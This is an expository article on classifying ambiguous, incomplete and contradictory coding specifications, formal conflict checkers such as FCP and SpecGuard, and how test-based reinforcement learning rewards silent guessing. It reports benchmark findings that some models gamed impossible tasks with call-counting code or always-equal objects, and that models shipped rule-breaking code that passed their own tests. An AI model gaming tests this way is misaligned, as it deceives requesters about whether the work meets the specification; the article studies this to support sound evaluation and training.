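# Telling ambiguous coding specifications from impossible ones, and rewarding the right response

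## What makes a coding specification ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files and running commands, usually until a set of tests passes. A coding task has a description in ordinary language, a codebase (the existing files that the new code must fit into) and tests (small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the output with a required value). The requester, the person or system that set the task, knows what the result should be, but the agent has only what the requester wrote down. The written task often leaves out some of what the requester knows, and occasionally it contains requirements that no program can satisfy together.

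Requirements engineers, who turn what a customer wants into specifications for programmers, had names for these defects long before language models wrote code. The defects are easier to tell apart with a simple picture of what a specification does.

### A specification as a filter on programs

Here, a specification includes the description, the tests and any rules that come with them. It includes the tests because the requester will judge a coding agent's code by them. This is broader than the usual definition. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard on requirements, defines a software requirements specification as a structured collection of functions, performance, design constraints and attributes, with no mention of tests.

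Take all the programs that the agent could write, strike out every one that breaks a requirement, and look at what remains.

- If no program remains, the task is impossible.
- If programs remain that behave differently on some input that matters, the task is underspecified.
- If all the remaining programs behave alike on the inputs that matter, the task is clear.

Many programs can satisfy a clear task, since two programs can do exactly the same thing with different variable names or loops. IEEE (1998) made a similar point in its recommended practice for software requirements, which states that a properly written specification "limits the range of valid designs" without picking one.

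*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) defines inconsistency and ambiguity using sets of programs. Let R be the set of requirements, and let H = {h : h ⊢ R} be the set of programs h that satisfy all of them. The task is inconsistent when H is empty. Let H* be the set of programs that pass the test cases or match the user's intent. The task is ambiguous when H* is only a part of H, so that some program satisfies every written requirement but is not what the requester wanted. This definition works for someone who builds training tasks and has the hidden specification, the full version of the task that the agent never sees. The agent does not know H*, so it cannot apply the definition. The filter therefore uses only the text, and a task is underspecified when two surviving programs differ on an input that matters, whichever of them the requester had in mind.

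That puts a lot of weight on "matters". For 5G, the mobile network standard, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, set two conditions. The situation must be reachable, because a missing rule for a state that no run ever enters changes nothing. And the possible resolutions must lead to observably different behaviour. They give a nasty case: a single legal message with an outdated session number frees one session on one 5G implementation and cuts the device's entire connection on another. Their tool proposed 197 openings in the standards, two experts accepted 185, and 60 produced a visible difference between two independent implementations. (A third implementation might have exposed more, so 60 is probably a floor.)

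Some gaps in a specification are deliberate. When Dang and colleagues gave whole standards to strong models without using their own method, the models mistook freedom that the standard grants on purpose for a defect in a third of their findings. The same mistake is easy to make with code, where requesters leave most internal choices to the programmer and would find questions about them tiresome. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must clarify a client's incomplete requirements, guards against this mistake in its grading. The grading model must name the behaviour that is still open and the different behaviour that remains possible before it can mark an answer as only partly settled. If there is no material difference, the answer keeps its full mark.

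### The rounding example

Suppose an online shop needs a function f, described only as "round the price to the nearest whole number." This is clear for 2.4 and 2.6 but does not settle 2.5, which lies exactly between 2 and 3. Programming languages handle such halves differently. JavaScript's Math.round rounds them toward positive infinity, so 5.5 becomes 6 and −5.5 becomes −5, according to MDN, a reference site for web developers. Python used to round halves away from zero but now rounds them to the nearest even number, so round(2.5) gives 2 instead of 3, according to a release note quoted by xtreak (2019) on the language's bug tracker.

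A reading is one precise interpretation of a specification. Here are three readings of the shop's one line:

| Reading | f(2.5) | f(3.5) | f(−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves go up (toward positive infinity) | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Halves go away from zero | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Halves go to the nearest even number | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Now the requester adds a test, f(2.5)==3, which rules out rounding halves to even. (A test with 3.5 would have ruled out nothing.) Rounding up and rounding away from zero both still pass, but for −2.5 the first gives −2 and the second gives −3. Whether the task is still underspecified depends on the codebase. The description and test are clear if f never receives a negative number. But a shop that books refunds as negative prices will eventually pass it −2.5, and the customer will get back either 2 or 3, depending on the reading. The example assumes such a shop from here on.

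Taken literally, the filter also accepts a program that rounds 2.5 up and 4.5 down, which nobody means by rounding. So in practice one counts only the readings that a requester could plausibly have in mind. Someone has to judge which readings are plausible, because no definition settles that.

Suppose a second test, f(2.5)==2, is added to the first. No deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, can return both 3 and 2 for 2.5, so the filter leaves no programs, whatever the description contains. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds its "conflicting" tasks this way, by duplicating an existing test and changing the required output in the copy. A program that isn't deterministic in this sense could pass both tests by counting its own calls and returning 3 the first time and 2 the second. *ImpossibleBench* reports that some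 models wrote code of this kind, while others returned an object whose equality check always comes out true. It counts both as cheating, because the code passes the tests without being a rounding function.

The description can also conflict with a test. Suppose the description reads "halves go up" and the only test is f(2.5)==2. A program that follows the description fails the test, and a program that passes the test violates the description. Since the description and the test both belong to the specification, no program can satisfy it. The "one-off" variants in *ImpossibleBench* create this kind of conflict by changing the required value in a single test. Zhong and colleagues told their agents to put the description first (they use "specification" for the description alone). Under that ranking, a correct program exists again, but it still fails the test.

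The two conflicts differ in how they affect training. No ordinary program can pass if the tests require both f(2.5)==3 and f(2.5)==2. But when the instruction "halves go up" is paired with the test f(2.5)==2, a wrong program can pass with a one-line call to Python's built-in round.

### The requirements engineers' terms

IEEE calls a specification unambiguous if every requirement in it has only one interpretation. An ambiguous requirement has several, each accepting its own set of programs, and the text permits any program that satisfies at least one of them. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), adds that the one interpretation must hold for all intended audiences. This matters because a JavaScript programmer and a Python programmer may each see a single obvious but different meaning in "round", and neither will notice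 that there is anything to ask. Vague wording causes more obvious errors. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) reworded a task that asks for the volume of a triangular prism, describing the prism as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". The model wrote a function for the area of a triangle.

IEEE requires a complete specification to define, among other things, a response to all realizable classes of input in all realizable situations, including invalid values. An incomplete specification has no rule, under any reading, for some input that matters. The shop's description, for example, has no rule for an empty price field. A program might return 0, return nothing or stop with an error, and the line about whole numbers does not settle which. In *ClarifyCoder*, every incomplete task is also ambiguous, because a missing requirement always allows programs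 that the requester does not want. It is still useful to distinguish the two terms and to use "underspecified" for both. Dang and colleagues call silence a "gap" and a choice between several permitted outcomes a "fork". They point out that somebody must write the missing rule to repair a gap, but tighten an existing rule to repair a fork. The distinction is not always sharp. The trouble with 2.5 can be described as two meanings of "round" or as a missing rule for ties, and the same answer from the requester fixes it.

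The notation is easy to misread because an empty set means a gap for Dang and colleagues but a contradiction in the filter. Dang and colleagues count the outcomes that the text prescribes, while the filter counts the programs that the text permits. If the text has no rule for a case, it prescribes no outcome for that case and so permits any outcome.

IEEE defines a set of requirements as consistent if no subset of them conflicts. One of its examples of a conflict is a requirement to add two inputs alongside another to multiply them. Three requirements can also conflict when any two of them are compatible, which IEEE's definition covers but *ClarifyCoder*'s condition, a clash between two requirements, does not. Suppose the shop's accountant requires a refund to cancel the purchase, so f(−x) = −f(x), and the tests are f(2.5)==3 and f(−2.5)==−2. Rounding halves away from zero satisfies the accountant's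 rule and the first test, rounding halves to even satisfies the rule and the second test, and rounding halves up satisfies both tests. No function satisfies all three requirements, because the rule and the first test force f(−2.5) to be −3. An agent that compares requirements only two at a time would miss this conflict.

A specification is contradictory only if no program can satisfy it under any reading. For example, the description "round the price to the nearest whole number" is compatible with the test `f(2.5)==2`, because rounding halves to the nearest even number satisfies both. A reader who assumes that halves round up will see a conflict, but it would be false to report that the task is impossible.

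Engineers also use "inconsistent" more broadly than "contradictory". IEEE counts two requirements as conflicting if one uses "prompt" and the other "cue" for the same request for input, and INCOSE wants requirements to use uniform units and not overlap. A programmer can usually still build from a document with these faults. By contrast, under the grading instructions in *SWE-Clar*, missing details alone don't count as contradictions.

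Benchmarks that use these terms do not always agree with the filter, so anyone who trains on their labels should check them. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) rewrites 164 short Python problems to contain the three defects. One problem asks for a list with every element incremented by 1. The ambiguous version says "incremented by a number", but its worked examples still turn [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4], so the number is already settled under the filter. Wu and Fard found it very difficult to make a description ambiguous when examples and function signatures revealed the answer, and they resorted to mixing incorrect requirements into the text. Another version, labelled both inconsistent and ambiguous, combines "incremented by a number" with examples that add 2. A program that adds 2 satisfies the description and every example, so the task is clear by the filter. The specification is wrong only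 in that the original author wanted 1. IEEE would call it not "correct", which is a separate defect, and no agent could detect it from the text.

### Impossible, or too hard for this agent

A task can be impossible because its requirements contradict each other or because a prerequisite is missing. If the shop's description asks for the price in euros at the rates in a certain file, and the agent can't access that file, the requirement is coherent but no program can meet it. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, call such problems unrealizable. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) defines this as the lack of any solution within a given search space of programs. The definition is useful because it refers to a search space. For a coding agent, the codebase, the available libraries and the requester's rules determine that space.

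An agent's repeated failure to solve a task does not prove that the task is impossible. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) explains that a systematic search will eventually find a solution if one exists, but proving that none exists requires showing that every program in an infinite space fails, which no general procedure can always decide. In *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019) tried their prover on 132 benchmark variants and proved 59 of them unrealizable. Existing solvers ran out of time on those 59, as they also can on problems that are solvable but hard.

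Proving that no program can meet a specification doesn't always require searching all programs. The shop's two tests require f(2.5) to be both 3 and 2, and that one-sentence conflict proves that no program can pass both. Formal tools can find less obvious conflicts once somebody has translated the requirements into logic. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) does this for a robot that helps people dress, and *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) does it with a language model as translator. "Feasible" does not mean the same as "possible" here, because INCOSE's definition of "feasible" includes cost, schedule and acceptable risk. A task that would exhaust the agent's budget is infeasible in that sense but may still be possible.

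### Three honest responses and the silent guess

A clarifying question is a question to the requester whose answer would change the program, such as "Should a refund of 2.50 be rounded to 2 or 3?" A question like "Shall I start now?" doesn't count, because its answer wouldn't change the program.

A stated assumption is an interpretation of the specification that the agent chooses, discloses and implements. For example, the agent might round halves away from zero and explain, along with the code, that it did so to make refunds cancel purchases. The requester can then overrule the choice without having to discover it first.

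An infeasibility report states that the task cannot be completed as written and gives the reason, for example that two tests require different outputs for the same input. Without the reason, the requester cannot tell an impossible task from an agent that gave up. Zhong and colleagues tried two partial forms. Their strictest prompt told the agent to stop, identify any flawed test and explain the flaw. In a separate experiment, the agent could end the run by submitting a fixed string that flagged the task for human intervention but gave no reason. Wu and Fard, by contrast, treat a clarifying question as the right reply to inconsistent requirements too. A report can also end with a question, such as which test should stand. The right response to a defect depends partly on whether anyone is available to answer.

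The remaining option is a silent guess, where the agent picks one reading, writes the code and delivers it without mentioning the choice. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) describes the usual set-up for code generation this way, with a model that must turn a possibly ambiguous input into a single program and cannot ask questions. The guess may well be right, but the requester learns that the agent made a choice only when a refund comes out wrong.

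### How test-based reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. An attempt is one run through the task, from the first step to the final code. The model in its current state is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible next step, given the task and everything the agent has done so far. With a test-based reward, the score comes from running tests on the agent's code, say 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. In one common variant, the policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each score with their average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the procedure weights each passing attempt by +0.75 and each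 failing one by −0.25. The score is the only guidance, so nobody has to show the model a correct program.

Suppose that in one of the shop's tasks the agent sees only f(2.5)==3, but the scoring also includes a test for −2.5. An attempt that ends with a clarifying question contains no code, so it scores 0. Guessing between the two remaining readings without asking scores 1 about half the time, so training favours guessing. If the tests instead require both f(2.5)==3 and f(2.5)==2, eight honest attempts all score 0, the average is 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. But if one of the eight attempts writes a function that counts its own calls so it can return different answers, it passes both tests. The average is then 0.125, and training reinforces the trick by +0.875, more than it reinforced the correct programs in the example above.

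## Checking a specification for conflicts and for open decisions

A checker can apply the filter indirectly by going through the inputs and working out which outputs the requirements allow, since no tool can list every program that an agent might write. If some input has no allowed output, the task is impossible, and if some input has more than one, the requester may have a decision to make. Checking for each condition takes a separate search. Both searches depend on how faithfully somebody has translated the text into logic, and a bad translation can make an ambiguous task look impossible.

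### Two queries

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, describes the Formal Context Protocol (FCP), a tool that runs both searches on a request before anyone has written code. Language models split the request into single requirements and translate each one into logic, which yields a reading in the sense used here. A solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, then does the searching. In plain words, it looks for two things:

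- A conflict is an input on which every possible output breaks some requirement.
- An open decision is an input on which two different outputs both meet every requirement.

Write ok(x, y) for "output y on input x meets every requirement". With ∃ for "there is", ∀ for "for every", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the queries are:

- conflict: ∃x ∀y ¬ok(x, y)
- open decision: ∃x ∃y ∃y′ (y ≠ y′ ∧ ok(x, y) ∧ ok(x, y′))

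In the rounding shop example, the tests f(2.5)==3 and f(2.5)==2 conflict. With only the first test, the result for 2.5 is settled, but the result for −2.5 is an open decision because the text allows both −2 and −3.

Some requirements relate one call to another. For example, the accountant's rule that a refund must cancel the purchase compares f(−x) with f(x). In these cases, x has to stand for a sequence of inputs and y for the sequence of outputs.

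Shashank's full definitions apply to such sequences. A conflict is an input sequence σ for which every output sequence τ breaks some requirement at a step up to which every assumption about the caller has held. A negative price therefore can't create a conflict if the reading assumes that prices are never negative. An open decision is a pair of behaviours π and π′ that both meet every requirement, agree on everything before some step t, receive the same input at t and give different outputs there. The two behaviours must share a history because a program may rightly answer differently after different earlier calls. Differences in outputs that the reading marks as "don't care" don't count, because the requester left those outputs open on purpose.

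A specification can contain both a conflict and an open decision. The filter hides this because a single conflict eliminates every program, leaving none to compare. Checking each input separately can show that a request is impossible at one price and open at another. The agent should then report the conflict to the requester and ask about the open decision.

It is easy to get the first query slightly wrong. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* tests for consistency by searching for one state in which all the requirements hold. This condition, ∃x ∃y ok(x, y), is much weaker, because a specification can meet it and still be impossible to satisfy on some other input. Amazon's coding tool Kiro uses a more precise query. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, the solver takes a rule and checks whether all the rules can hold while that rule's condition is active.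 In its example, one rule says an order without stock must go on backorder and another says no order may go on backorder, so the check correctly fails.

But this query can report conflicts that don't exist, because a specification may legitimately rule a situation out. Shashank tried a similar definition on a consistent hardware specification and got dozens of these spurious conflicts. The dialysis requirements in *Neurosymbolic Auditing* also rule a situation out. One requirement covers venous pressure falling below a limit, and another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. A machine that keeps the pressure up satisfies both, because the first requirement never applies.

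Missing background knowledge also causes false findings. In Kiro's example, engineers rarely write down that nobody can refund a payment twice. Without such facts, the solver reports conflicts and gaps in situations that never arise.

### The checkout example

A store asks for a function checkout(subtotal, coupon, member) that follows seven rules. Shipping costs $4.99 for orders under $50 and is free for orders of $50 or more. Adding items to the cart must never lower the amount charged.

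Each rule is reasonable, but a cart of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping and a cart of $50.00 costs $50.00. The customer adds one cent of goods and pays $4.98 less. In cents, with c(s) as the charge for a subtotal s:

- The shipping rule gives c(4999) = 4999 + 499 = 5498 and c(5000) = 5000.
- The rule about adding items requires c(4999) ≤ c(5000), which would mean 5498 ≤ 5000.

No outputs for this pair of calls satisfy both rules. FCP found the pair in 17 to 65 seconds, depending on the reading. A more general search that FCP also runs missed the pair and reported that the rules were consistent, because none of its candidate inputs lay on the $50 threshold. The solver does better when it tries the constants in the request and the values next to them. Shashank proves that any conflict FCP reports is real for the reading being checked. However, the specification may still contain a conflict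 when a search finds none.

FCP ended with three questions for the store:

| Question | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule gives way at $50? | Conflict | The calls at 4,999 and 5,000 cents |
| Does "$50" mean the price before or after discounts? | Open decision between two readings | A flagged phrase, and programs that differ on 406 calls |
| Which way does half a cent round? | Open decision within one reading | A member's 5-cent order may cost 4 or 5 cents |

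The solver found the half-cent case by itself. A 10% member's discount reduces a price of 5 cents to 4.5 cents, and "round to the nearest cent" allows either 4 or 5 cents.

The second query could not have found the question about the $50. All three formal readings of the request measured the $50 before discounts, so none of them left anything to decide. The question remained because the language model that split up the request had flagged the phrase "orders under $50" as ambiguous. The code later confirmed the ambiguity, since two of three models measured the $50 after discounts. The second query finds what a reading leaves open, so it misses any ambiguity that the translator has already resolved.

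The conflict remains however the two open questions are answered. A customer with no coupon and no membership pays the same price before and after discounts, and neither $49.99 nor $50.00 includes a half cent. The checkout task is therefore contradictory and calls for an infeasibility report.

Shashank gave the request to three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5. All three mentioned the conflict in their replies but still wrote code. Haiku's program charged $4.98 for shipping at exactly $50.00. Opus's program lowered the shipping fee as orders approached the threshold, down to 2 cents on an order of $49.98. Sonnet's program kept free shipping and let the charge drop. The models wrote between 134 and 745 tests for their own code, and each program passed its tests but broke a rule of the request.

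### Ten tasks with planted conflicts

The checkout function was one of ten code tasks, each a short request in which Shashank had planted a conflict and a few ambiguities. Two separate copies of Claude Opus 5.5 translated each request into logic. A "gold" reading, which records the intended meaning, served only for grading. Some of the conflicts:

| Task | Rules that clash | Simplest clash found | What all three models did |
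|---|---|---|---|
| Card masking | Keep the last four digits; never show more than a quarter | One 12-digit card number | Showed three digits |
| Payment retry | Keep trying until the charge succeeds; make at most three attempts | Three errors in a row | Stopped after three |
| Order placement | Refund and release after a failed booking; make at most four service calls | One refused booking | Undid the order, in five calls |
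| Loyalty points | The tier follows the points; the tier never goes down | Earn 50,000 points, check the tier, redeem one, check again | Kept the tier |

FCP used the two translations to find nine of the ten conflicts before any code existed. Every program the three models then wrote violated the gold reading somewhere, with 33 violations in all, yet passed its own tests. Anyone who trusted those tests would have accepted all 33, whereas FCP wrongly certified three. The three models resolved the conflict the same way in nine of the ten tasks, so agreement between models is not evidence that a request is consistent.

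All three wrong certificates came from the one task whose conflict FCP missed. In that task, a gift card has a $500 cap and earns a $5 bonus on loads of $100 or more. The function must refuse a load "that would take it over" the cap. Taken literally, this rule allows a load of $495.01 onto an empty card, and the bonus then pushes the balance to $500.01. Both translators and all three models counted the bonus when deciding whether to refuse, which rejects the load and removes the conflict.

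Shashank scores this as a hidden contradiction. Under the definitions used here it is an ambiguous specification, since working programs exist under one plausible reading. FCP still made a mistake by certifying the rule about which loads the function must accept without waiting to learn whether the bonus counts. It had asked that question because the phrase was flagged as ambiguous in the rule about the cap, but the rule about loads, which also depends on the answer, had no flag. After seeing this failure, Shashank added a step in which another translator deliberately adopts the reading that none of the others chose. This step removed all three wrong certificates, and a refined version kept 84 of the 87 correct ones.

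For noticing conflicts, the solver doesn't add much to simply asking a model. The models' own summaries named the conflict in 25 of 30 cases, and Opus, asked without tools, named it in 81 of 90 replies, though no summary or reply mentioned the loyalty-points conflict. Shashank also ran FCP on the original and defective versions of 20 problems from *HumanEvalComm*. FCP asked a question backed by the solver on 34 of the 53 defective versions it could process. The same model without tools, told to ask before coding, asked about 56 of 60. Some of those labels are doubtful, as the "incremented by a number" problem showed, so neither figure measures accuracy cleanly. The solver does provide evidence that the requester can check by hand, such as two calls at $49.99 and $50.00. Shashank planted the ten conflicts in short requests, so the result of nine out of ten is probably too optimistic.

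### SpecGuard: proving that a description and its tests conflict

FCP works from the request and looks for conflicts among its rules. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for a conflict between the description and the tests, which is where a test-based reward does its damage. Their tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source Python projects. SpecGuard tries to prove the statement

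¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

which means that no implementation f satisfies both the formal version of the description and the formal version of the tests. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

In one example, an issue in the web framework Django asks for years with four digits, so that year 1 appears as 0001. Biyani and Dvijotham's altered test demands 001. SpecGuard proceeds as follows:

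1. A language model reads the issue and the codebase but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean function. Here the function pads the year with zeros to four characters. The tests stay hidden because a corrupted test would otherwise corrupt the specification too.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to judge or repair them. It records the scenario (year 1, format Y) and the demanded result, "001".
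3. In a third call, the model writes a connector, which turns each test scenario into an input for the specification and compares the output with the demand. The input must come from the scenario and never from the demanded value. If the specification cannot express the scenario, the connector returns "none".
4. Lean computes the result. The specification gives "0001" and the test demands "001", so any program that agrees with the specification must fail the test.

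SpecGuard's verdict is "conflict", "no conflict" or "inconclusive". The evidence for a conflict may be a Lean proof, or only the observation that the specification and the test disagree when run. "No conflict" does not prove that a working program exists. "Inconclusive" means SpecGuard could not connect the tests to the specification, or some step failed.

The proof covers only the two translations. It is evidence about the original task to the extent that both are faithful, and Lean cannot check that.

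### What SpecGuard found, and how often it was wrong

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks in the manner of *ImpossibleBench*'s one-off variants. They also ran SpecGuard on the unaltered originals to count false alarms. For comparison, a model judge with access to the code and tests gave its opinion five times, and the majority decided. The figures are percentages:

| Checker | Conflicts found | Of all tasks, proved in Lean | Declared free of conflict | Inconclusive | False alarms on originals |
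|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| Model judge with GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

With the same underlying model, the judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard. The judge's majority vote was never "inconclusive", although that answer was allowed, so it cleared the 39.8% of altered tasks in which it found no conflict as sound. SpecGuard cleared only 8.1% and withheld judgment on the others in which it found no conflict. Whether withholding judgment is an advantage depends on what happens to the inconclusive tasks. Setting them all aside would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but it would also remove roughly 24% of the sound tasks.

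Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong flags when few tasks are contradictory. If 50 of 1,000 training tasks were contradictory, then at these rates SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about 29 of them along with 57 sound tasks, so most of its flags would be wrong. The judge would flag about 30 contradictory tasks and 22 sound ones.

SpecGuard does better when it is given the original test along with the altered one. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol found 73.9% of the conflicts and proved 67.0%. Someone who makes impossible tasks by altering tests has both versions, so these are the relevant figures for checking that an alteration created a conflict. The gain also shows that the main difficulty is in the connector. Of 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% went wrong there and none in Lean's proof checking.

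An annotator with Lean experience read 60 of the proofs, 15 from each of four models, and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3. One of the eight flawed proofs came from a task where the altered test required an error, but the issue called for a figure to save normally. The Lean specification had no way to express an error, so the connector returned "false". The verdict was right, but the same proof would have worked whatever the test required. The audit covered only correct verdicts, so it gives no information about the proofs behind false alarms.

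Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub projects during 2026. SpecGuard reported nine of them, eight with a Lean proof, found no conflict in one, and was inconclusive on twelve. Its detection rate was lower than on the altered tasks, though 22 cases are too few to say by how much.

### Tests about behaviour that the issue never mentions

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerns behaviour that the issue does not specify. For example, one issue in the mathematics library SymPy is about stacking matrices that have no rows or no columns, but the altered test changes an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. The issue does not cover matrix products, so it cannot contradict the test. The model wrote a specification that covers only matrix shapes, the connector returned "none" for the product, and SpecGuard correctly gave the verdict "inconclusive".

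Biyani and Dvijotham regard "inconclusive" as the right verdict for all 51 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it in 56.9% of the runs. SpecGuard produced a Lean proof of a conflict in 32.0% of the runs, or about 49 of 153, with three runs per task.

The benchmark counts these proofs as successes because somebody did corrupt the test and the label is "conflict". They contribute almost 5 of the 51.1 percentage points in the headline rate. But if the issue leaves the behaviour open, the answer that contradicts the test must have come from somewhere else. The model may have found it in the codebase. For example, a matrix product has a correct value whether or not the issue mentions it, and a test that expects 8 for it is wrong. Or the model may have guessed. The proof looks the same in both cases, but the conflict is real only if the answer came from the codebase.

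On the altered tasks a guess does no visible harm, since every label is "conflict" anyway. On an ordinary task it does.

### How a guess turns an open decision into a conflict

SpecGuard's specification is a function that returns exactly one output for each input, so it cannot record that the issue allows two. The model had to settle whatever the text left open in order to write the function.

Let S(x) be the set of outputs that the text allows on input x, and let g(x) be the member of S(x) that the formal specification returns. A test that requires output t conflicts with the text if t is not in S(x), but the checker reports a conflict if t ≠ g(x). These conditions are equivalent when S(x) has only one member. When it has more, the checker also reports a conflict for tests that require an allowed output other than g(x).

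In the rounding shop, the description allows both 2 and 3 for 2.5. A model that follows Python's convention writes a specification with g(2.5) = 2, but the requester's test is f(2.5)==3. Lean correctly proves that no program can agree with this specification and pass the test. The task is still possible, because the description allows a program that returns 3. The test only chooses between the two values that the description left open, and the checker wrongly treats that choice as a contradiction.

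*Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes the same pressure in the usual set-up for writing Lean specifications, where a model must formalize a description in one go and so has to resolve any ambiguities silently. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation, names two main difficulties beyond getting a specification to compile: choosing how strict to make it and committing to a single interpretation of ambiguous text.

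Models translate precise text well. Biyani and Dvijotham tested specification writing separately on 187 competition-style problems, and 180 of the resulting specifications were provably equivalent to the human-written versions. On Shashank's hardware documents, which contained planted ambiguities and contradictions, only 44 of 98 translations matched the intended meaning. The two studies used different models and subjects, so the gap only suggests that these flaws make translation less accurate.

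*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has useful terms for the two ways a translation can go wrong. Let E be the set of behaviours that the requester intends and F the set that the formal version admits. The translation is sound if F ⊆ E, so that it admits nothing unintended. It is complete if E ⊆ F, so that it rejects nothing intended. (For ambiguous text, that paper takes E to be the reading the user has in mind. A checker doesn't know which that is, so the cautious choice for E is everything that some plausible reading allows.)

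The two queries depend on different properties of the translation. A report of a conflict relies on completeness (E ⊆ F), because if nothing in F passes the tests, then nothing in E does either. A report of an open decision relies on soundness (F ⊆ E), because any two behaviours that F admits are then both ones the requester might want. A translation that is too strict therefore leads to false reports of conflicts and missed open decisions, while one that is too loose has the opposite effect. Shashank also encountered a translation that was too loose. The open-decision query found a free choice in one hardware design because the gold reading was missing a requirement.

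*Validating Autoformalized Specifications* gives an example of the strict error in an unambiguous task. The task is to find the last position at which a list descends, and the intended answer is −1 if it never does. A formula that requires the answer to be the largest such position rejects −1, so no output satisfies it on a sorted list, and a valid task looks impossible.

Benchmark tests often require choices that the task description leaves open. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge whether every reasonable fix for an issue would pass its tests. Both models answered no for 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had already screened, and for 35% of the 731 public tasks in its successor, SWE-bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, the pair correctly flagged 89% of the overly specific tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the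 acceptable ones.

One of their examples is a Django date widget that crashes when a request contains an enormous year. The issue is a request to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the function returns exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. Returning the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would be a sensible fix. A specification that required this fix would conflict with the test, and Lean would confirm the conflict. But a program that returns "0-0-0" satisfies both the issue and the test, so an infeasibility report would be false. The agent should instead ask or state an assumption, because nobody has told it about "0-0-0".

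OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit that judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks broken, categorizes prompts that omit something the hidden tests enforce separately from prompts that are misleading or contradict the tests. Its reviewing agents had access to the whole repository, because nearby code and conventions often settle what looks ambiguous in the description. A checker should look at that code and those conventions before it reports an open decision.

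The safeguard against invented conflicts follows from the definition of a contradictory specification, which requires every plausible reading r to have a conflict:

for every r: ∃x ∀y ¬okᵣ(x, y)

If a request has even one reading without a conflict, a question about what the user meant should replace the infeasibility report. The checkout request fails under every reading that anyone proposed, but the gift card request has a reading that works. Shashank's study has another request with a workable reading, for a product-launch email with a greeting, three features, a benefit after each feature and a body "under 7 sentences". FCP proved in 12 seconds that no email can meet the literal reading, which counts the greeting and so requires seven sentences. A model judge did not count the greeting and called the request satisfiable. Shashank accepts that reading as defensible, so the useful response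 is to ask whether the greeting counts.

Shashank's extra translators take up only phrases that a model has already flagged as ambiguous, so they can't help when the model misses the second reading. For eight requirements across the code tasks, both ordinary translators accepted behaviour that the gold reading rejects. An extra translator could expose the error in five of them.

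## Detecting unclear specifications with the model's own judgment and samples

Formal checking takes several model calls and a solver, and a translator can still resolve an ambiguity without recording it. Two methods skip the translation and take less compute: asking a language model whether the description is clear, and having the model write the program several times and looking for disagreement among the versions.

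### Asking a model to classify the description

Larbi and colleagues tested the first method on two standard sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974). GPT-4 rewrote each description three times, once for each defect. One MBPP problem asks for the n smallest items from a dataset. The incomplete version asks only for "items from a dataset", and the contradictory version asks for the n smallest items "but return one item only". Five researchers checked the rewritten descriptions. They judged 85% natural enough for a real user to have written and found the intended defect in 93%. The team repaired the rest by hand and reviewed them again until all were acceptable.

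Seven models then labelled 300 original and 300 rewritten descriptions as clear or unclear. Larbi and colleagues scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels, 0 for labels unrelated to the truth and −1 for labels that are all wrong. With 300 of each, a model that is equally accurate on clear and unclear descriptions scores 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. The scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, so even the best model was right only about three times in four.

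The models also confused the defects with each other. When asked to name the defect in an unclear description, GPT-4 scored 0.55 on HumanEval and the larger Qwen2.5 model scored 0.50, but most of the others scored 0.30 or less. Most models recognized contradictions best and ambiguity worst. The published accuracies are per defect, so they don't show which wrong label a model chose. When asked to explain the problem, the models almost always gave an unclear or irrelevant answer. Confusing "ambiguous" with "incomplete" does little harm because both call for a question or a stated assumption, but confusing either with "contradictory" leads to the wrong response.

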